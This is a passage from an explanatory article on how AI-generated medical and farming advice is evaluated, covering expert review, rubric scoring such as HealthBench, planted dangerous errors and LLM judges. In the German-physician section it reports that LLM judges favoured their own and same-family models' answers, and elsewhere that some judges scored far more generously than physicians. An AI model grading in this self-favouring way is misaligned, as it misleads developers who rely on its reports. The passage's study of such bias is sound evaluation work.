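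Two reviewers independently rate 20% of the answers. If they differ by more than one point on any scale, a senior agronomist decides. Another 10% of the queue consists of answers that already have ratings, so Digital Green can tell if a reviewer has become stricter or more lenient. Reviewers exclude any answer that recommends a banned pesticide or omits a required safety instruction. Excluding these answers is safer than giving them a low mark for safety, which a high mark for tone could offset.

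Reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time on doses and application rates. They agreed less on practices, such as whether to use organic or chemical treatments and when to act in local conditions. Digital Green doesn't give a figure for agreement on practices, but it attributes the disagreement to legitimate differences between regions and methods. When two approaches are valid, reviewers record both.

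Two agronomists can agree on a dose and both be wrong, for example if they learned from the same outdated manual. Most answers also have only one reviewer, so if that person overlooks a wrong dose, nobody else is likely to catch it.

If the four reviewers handled all 11,966 answers for Bihar and rated a fifth of them twice, each did about 3,600 reviews. At ten minutes per review, that is 600 hours each, or 15 full working weeks. Digital Green saves time by concentrating on the roughly 20% of question types that make up 70% of farmers' queries. This is sensible, but experts then see fewer answers about rare pests and unusual crops, where a language model may be less reliable.

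### A high overall rating can hide a harmful instruction

Reviewers can identify a dangerous error and still give the answer a high score if their scoring form averages several qualities. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* (Reis, Albergaria and colleagues, 2026), 62 Brazilian doctors, nurses and dentists wrote prescriptions for invented patients. A language model then turned each prescription into instructions for the patient, and the prescriber rated them without knowing which model had written them.

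The form had ten statements, two for each of five qualities. One statement was that the instructions were correct and consistent with accepted practice, and another was that they contained harmful or incorrect information. Prescribers rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the ratings into a score out of 100, with correctness counting twice as much as completeness. Prescribers recorded specific errors separately, including instructions that could lead to incorrect use of the medicine.

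| Model | Median overall score | Instructions that could lead to incorrect use |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.0 | 88.4 | 15 of 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.5 | 19 of 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with official medicine leaflets | 79.9 | 19 of 66 |

ChatGPT's median was 22 points higher than the basic Llama model's, but prescribers still found potentially dangerous instructions in almost a quarter of its texts. The small differences in the last column could easily be due to chance.

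The scoring formula helps explain how both results can be true. Suppose a prescriber strongly agrees that the instructions contain harmful or incorrect information but gives the best rating on the other nine statements. The instructions lose 8 of the 56 weighted points and score 85.7. If the prescriber also strongly disagrees that the instructions are correct, the score is still 71.4, above the basic Llama model's median.

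Ratings of the same model on the same case also varied widely, with standard deviations from 4% to 86% of the average score. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the texts, because each prescriber wrote their own prescription.

### How HealthBench uses rubrics

A rubric lets experts decide in advance which details matter and how much. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar test for Chinese medicine and hospitals, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

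Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Positive points reward something the answer should do, and negative points penalise something it should avoid. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks whether the answer meets each one. The score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the number of points for criterion *i*, and *m<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The denominator includes only the positive points, so a perfect answer scores 1.

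Suppose an agronomist writes this rubric for the question about fertilising rice:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Recommends about 60 kg of urea per hectare | 8 |
| Gives the date as about 21 days after transplanting | 6 |
| Says that the soil should be moist | 3 |
| Warns against spreading before heavy rain | 3 |
| Recommends more than 100 kg of urea per hectare | −10 |

The maximum is 20 points. If the grader makes no mistakes, five possible answers score as follows:

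| Answer | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correct, in any wording | 20 | 100% |
| No dose, everything else correct | 12 | 60% |
| 600 kg of urea, everything else correct | 2 | 10% |
| 60 kg of potash, everything else correct | 12 | 60% |
| Everything correct, plus advice to spray a banned insecticide | 20 | 100% |

The correct answer no longer loses marks for its wording, and the overdose scores far below an answer with no dose. Without the last criterion, those two answers would score the same. But the agronomist didn't anticipate the potash or the insecticide, so the potash answer scores no worse than one that omits the dose, and the answer with the banned insecticide gets full marks.

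The size of the penalty is also a matter of judgement. If the penalty for recommending too much urea were 5 points instead of 10, the answer with the overdose would score 35%. *GAPS* (2025), which describes a competing medical test, criticises HealthBench because its physicians set the weights without clearly explaining them or formally linking them to medical evidence.

Averaging hides rare errors here too. One overdose in 100 otherwise perfect answers lowers the average only to 99.1%.

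### Checking the grader against physicians

OpenAI tested GPT-4.1's grading on 34 general criteria that several physicians had agreed on. Physicians had made 60,896 judgements of whether answers met these criteria. OpenAI measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", and GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, repeated the check on a sample and got 0.707.

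Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would have a macro-F1 of about 0.44. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of only 0.672 when physicians are compared with one another. By this measure, GPT-4.1 agrees with a physician at least as well as another physician does.

However, a grader could do well on this test and still overlook a misplaced decimal point in a dose. The 34 criteria cover general behaviour, such as whether an answer sends the patient to emergency care when necessary or asks for missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) used three language models to classify the criteria and found that 70% required a value judgement.

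Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, and Borgohain and Mariathas also studied why. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. Most of the rest was specific to the case. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguous, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Fuller questions might therefore reduce disagreement, although missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

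The choice of grader can also change the scores. *MeditronFO* used a different language model, Gemma-4-31B, to grade OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Gemma's grades matched physicians' grades almost as closely as GPT-4.1's did, with an agreement score of 0.698, but its score for gpt-oss-120b was 6.9 points higher than the one OpenAI reported. On HealthBench's hardest questions, the difference was 11.6 points. Graders can be about equally accurate but differ in leniency, so scores from different graders aren't comparable.

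HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, rose quickly at first. OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-4o scored 32.0% and its later o3 model 59.8%. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o scored zero and o3 31.6%. But *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that performance in the worst cases was about a third lower than average. The worst cases matter because a patient usually sees only one answer, which may be one of the bad ones.

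OpenAI has since added a version for clinicians, HealthBench Professional. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, performs about as well as the company's most advanced models on a combination of health tests that includes HealthBench Professional. A pharmacist can't learn from a combined score how often a model gets a dose wrong.

### Planted errors that rubrics miss

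Farrow and colleagues tested whether rubrics detect dangerous errors. They started with answers that o3 had written to questions from HealthBench and two other medical tests. A second model, which had not seen the rubric, inserted one error into each answer. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed contraindications (reasons a patient shouldn't take a drug) and invented evidence. Twelve reviewers with clinical training examined 117 pairs of answers from HealthBench. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

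The original and altered answers often received the same rubric score. In the researchers' main example, a dose a hundred times too high did not change the score. Rubrics worked best when a criterion covered the specific fact that was wrong, and worst when the error was an unexpected addition, like the banned insecticide in the rice example.

A separate experiment by Farrow and colleagues shows how much rubrics rely on factual criteria to detect false answers. They used 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers, with detailed rubrics that a language model had written, and measured how often the correct answer scored higher, counting a tie as half. For the false answers that were hardest to detect, the rate was 0.79, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When they removed the criteria about specific facts, it fell to 0.66, and ties rose from 4% to 39%. Criteria such as "relevant" and "complete"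 did little to separate true answers from false ones.

Farrow and colleagues also added criteria aimed at known types of error. The new criteria caught more of the planted errors, but someone had to anticipate those errors, and the criteria also flagged some of the original answers.

Rubrics don't always come from experts. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests how well systems summarise clinical evidence, a script generated the rubrics from structured facts, and physicians had not finished reviewing them when the results were published. Before trusting a rubric score, a developer should find out who wrote the criteria and whether they include the critical details.

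### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can also grade an answer without a detailed rubric. It receives the question, the answer, usually one or more reference answers, and a short description of each rating. In *MORQA*, Yim and colleagues had several models rate medical answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shows how well the three strongest judges agreed with experts on the overall quality of the English answers, measured by the same average of three correlation coefficients as before.

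| Answers | BERTScore | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Consumer health | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Wounds | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The judges were clearly better than BERTScore on questions about wounds, only slightly better on skin, and no better on consumer health. Even their best results are too weak for deciding whether a particular answer is safe.

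One problem is that the rating scale in the instructions has no rating that fits a complete answer with one wrong dose. A 0 is for an incomplete answer that may contain incorrect advice, a 0.5 is for an incomplete answer that is partly correct, and a 1 is for a complete and correct answer.

The judges also depended heavily on the reference answers. When Yim and colleagues removed them, GPT-4o's correlation with the experts fell to 0.18 on skin and 0.24 on wounds, and Gemini's fell to 0.14 and 0.19. BERTScore, which had the references, correlated better with the experts than both judges did on skin and about as well on wounds. The judges date from 2024, and the drop might be smaller with newer models, which answer medical questions more accurately.

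Collis and colleagues are more optimistic about judging without references. Their LLM judge was the only measure that tracked the agronomists' ratings on more than one criterion, and its ratings were similar to theirs, though sometimes slightly lower. The researchers conclude that an LLM judge can stand in for experts in a broad assessment and could even replace sets of reference answers, but that finer comparisons need more precise tests.

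The *MORQA* results suggest caution in dropping the references. The farming test supports using a judge to confirm that a system is generally good, but it had so few bad answers that it provides little evidence that a judge can find them.

### Judges compared with German physicians

A much larger study found closer agreement on short answers. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, took 3,800 questions, each with one gap to fill, from flashcards that German medical students use. Five language models answered them, and ten physicians and nine LLM judges marked the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained. All ten physicians rated the same 200 questions, and two or three rated each of the others.

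The researchers measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of answers on which two raters agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree by chance. On the 200 shared questions, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority view. Individual physicians averaged 0.709 when each was compared with the majority of the other nine. Raw agreement was 87.8% for the judge and 88.3% for the average physician.

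This is strong evidence that a judge can mark short answers against a reference about as well as a physician can. Long answers are harder to mark, because one wrong dose may be surrounded by correct advice. Philipp and colleagues say their results don't establish clinical safety.

They also found that judges tended to favour their own answers. Four of the five models that both wrote and judged answers marked their own as correct more often than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth did so less often. In five of six comparisons, judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family. The comparison was with other judges, not physicians, so some of the difference could come from the other judges being too strict.

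The model judges also rarely abstained, and two of the strongest never did, whereas the typical physician abstained about 14% of the time on the hardest questions and 3% on the easiest. A service that sends an answer to an expert only when the model judge abstains would therefore send almost none.

Combining judges didn't help much. The best panel of five had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though the researchers chose the panel using the same questions they scored it on. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes an earlier study in which a panel of smaller models beat a single large judge, but on general questions rather than medical ones.

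### Generous marks and missed dangers

Some language-model judges give much higher scores than physicians do. *BanTMedQA* (Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on real patients' questions from Bangladesh. GPT-4.1 Mini judged the models' answers by comparing them with ones written by doctors, and two physicians rated 600 answers on the same five-point scale. On questions in standard Bangla, the judge's average was higher than the physicians' for all eight models. For GPT-5-Mini, the judge's average was 80% and the physicians' was 58%.

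The judge's generosity varied between systems, which changed their ranking. On English questions, the judge gave GPT-5-Mini 81% and Gemini-3-Flash 72%, while the physicians gave them 61% and 74%. A developer who relied on the judge would have picked the model that the physicians rated lower. If the 600 answers were spread evenly across models and languages, each of the physicians' averages is based on only about 25 answers, so their ranking is uncertain too. Across all 600 answers, the judge's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.53 with the physicians'.

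Evidence on whether language models can detect dangerous errors is mixed. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which five language models judged 1,080 answers to patients' questions, and three experts labelled each answer. The models matched the experts' label 98% of the time on whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus, but serious errors were rare, so a judge that approved every answer would also have scored well. The models matched the experts only 70% of the time on how much harm an answer could do, and 68% on whether important content was missing.

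The same study therefore included 35 plausible answers that deliberately contradicted scientific consensus. The judges failed only once, on a subtle error about how a rare disease spreads. This is encouraging, but an answer that contradicts medical consensus may be easier to detect than one with a single wrong number. Farrow and colleagues cite an earlier test in which researchers planted flaws in good answers and judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time.

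Language models remain attractive as judges because they are fast. In another study that Genovese and colleagues review, a language model took 22 seconds to assess a summary of a patient's records, while physicians took about ten minutes. In a third study, clinicians needed 1,618 hours to check 13,290 statements about patients' hospital stays.

### Combining the methods

A service can run fast checks on every answer and reserve expert review for the cases where it is most likely to make a difference. The evidence for each step below comes from a separate study, so it isn't clear how well the steps would work together.

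Fixed rules can check doses and banned products before an answer reaches the user. The Bengali service KrishokTech caught nearly all the planted dose errors this way. Digital Green's reviewers already exclude answers that recommend banned pesticides, and a program could apply the same rule to every answer if it had an up-to-date list of banned products.

For testing new versions of a system, experts can write a rubric with a separate criterion for each critical detail, since Farrow and colleagues found that factual criteria detect the most errors. Any answer that contradicts a critical detail should fail, whatever its total score. Otherwise it could still score well, as harmful instructions could in the Brazilian study. *ClinConsensus* has a similar rule for completeness and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria.

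A judge can then apply the rubric. *MORQA* supports giving it reference answers, and the German study supports preferring a judge from a different model family than the system being graded. Specific yes-or-no questions also seem to help. In *RubricsTree* (2026), a study of personal health assistants, a judge that used such questions had a kappa of 0.79 with experts, compared with 0.43 for a judge that used general principles. But *NPCBench* (2026), which tests advice on a cancer of the nose and throat, reports only 0.39 to 0.55 for four judges that also marked individual criteria. Developers should therefore test a judge against their own experts before relying on it.

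Experts should review the answers that these checks flag, along with a random sample of the rest. Suppose a service gives 1,000 answers a day, ten of them dangerous, and its checks flag eight of the ten and 5% of the safe ones. Experts then read about 58 answers instead of 1,000, but the checks miss two dangerous answers. If the experts also read 100 of the remaining 942, they have only about a 20% chance of finding either of the two that day. Over a month, they would find about six of the 60 missed answers, enough to roughly estimate how many the checks miss.

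If experts find no dangerous errors in *n* randomly chosen answers, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 300 answers, that upper limit is one in 100. The calculation assumes that the experts notice every dangerous error, which is a reason to have two of them read some answers independently, as Digital Green does.

Reviewers also need to know what the user asked and any relevant circumstances, such as the manure on the field or the patient's other medicines. When they find a new kind of error, they can add a criterion for it, so the next version of the system has to meet that criterion too.
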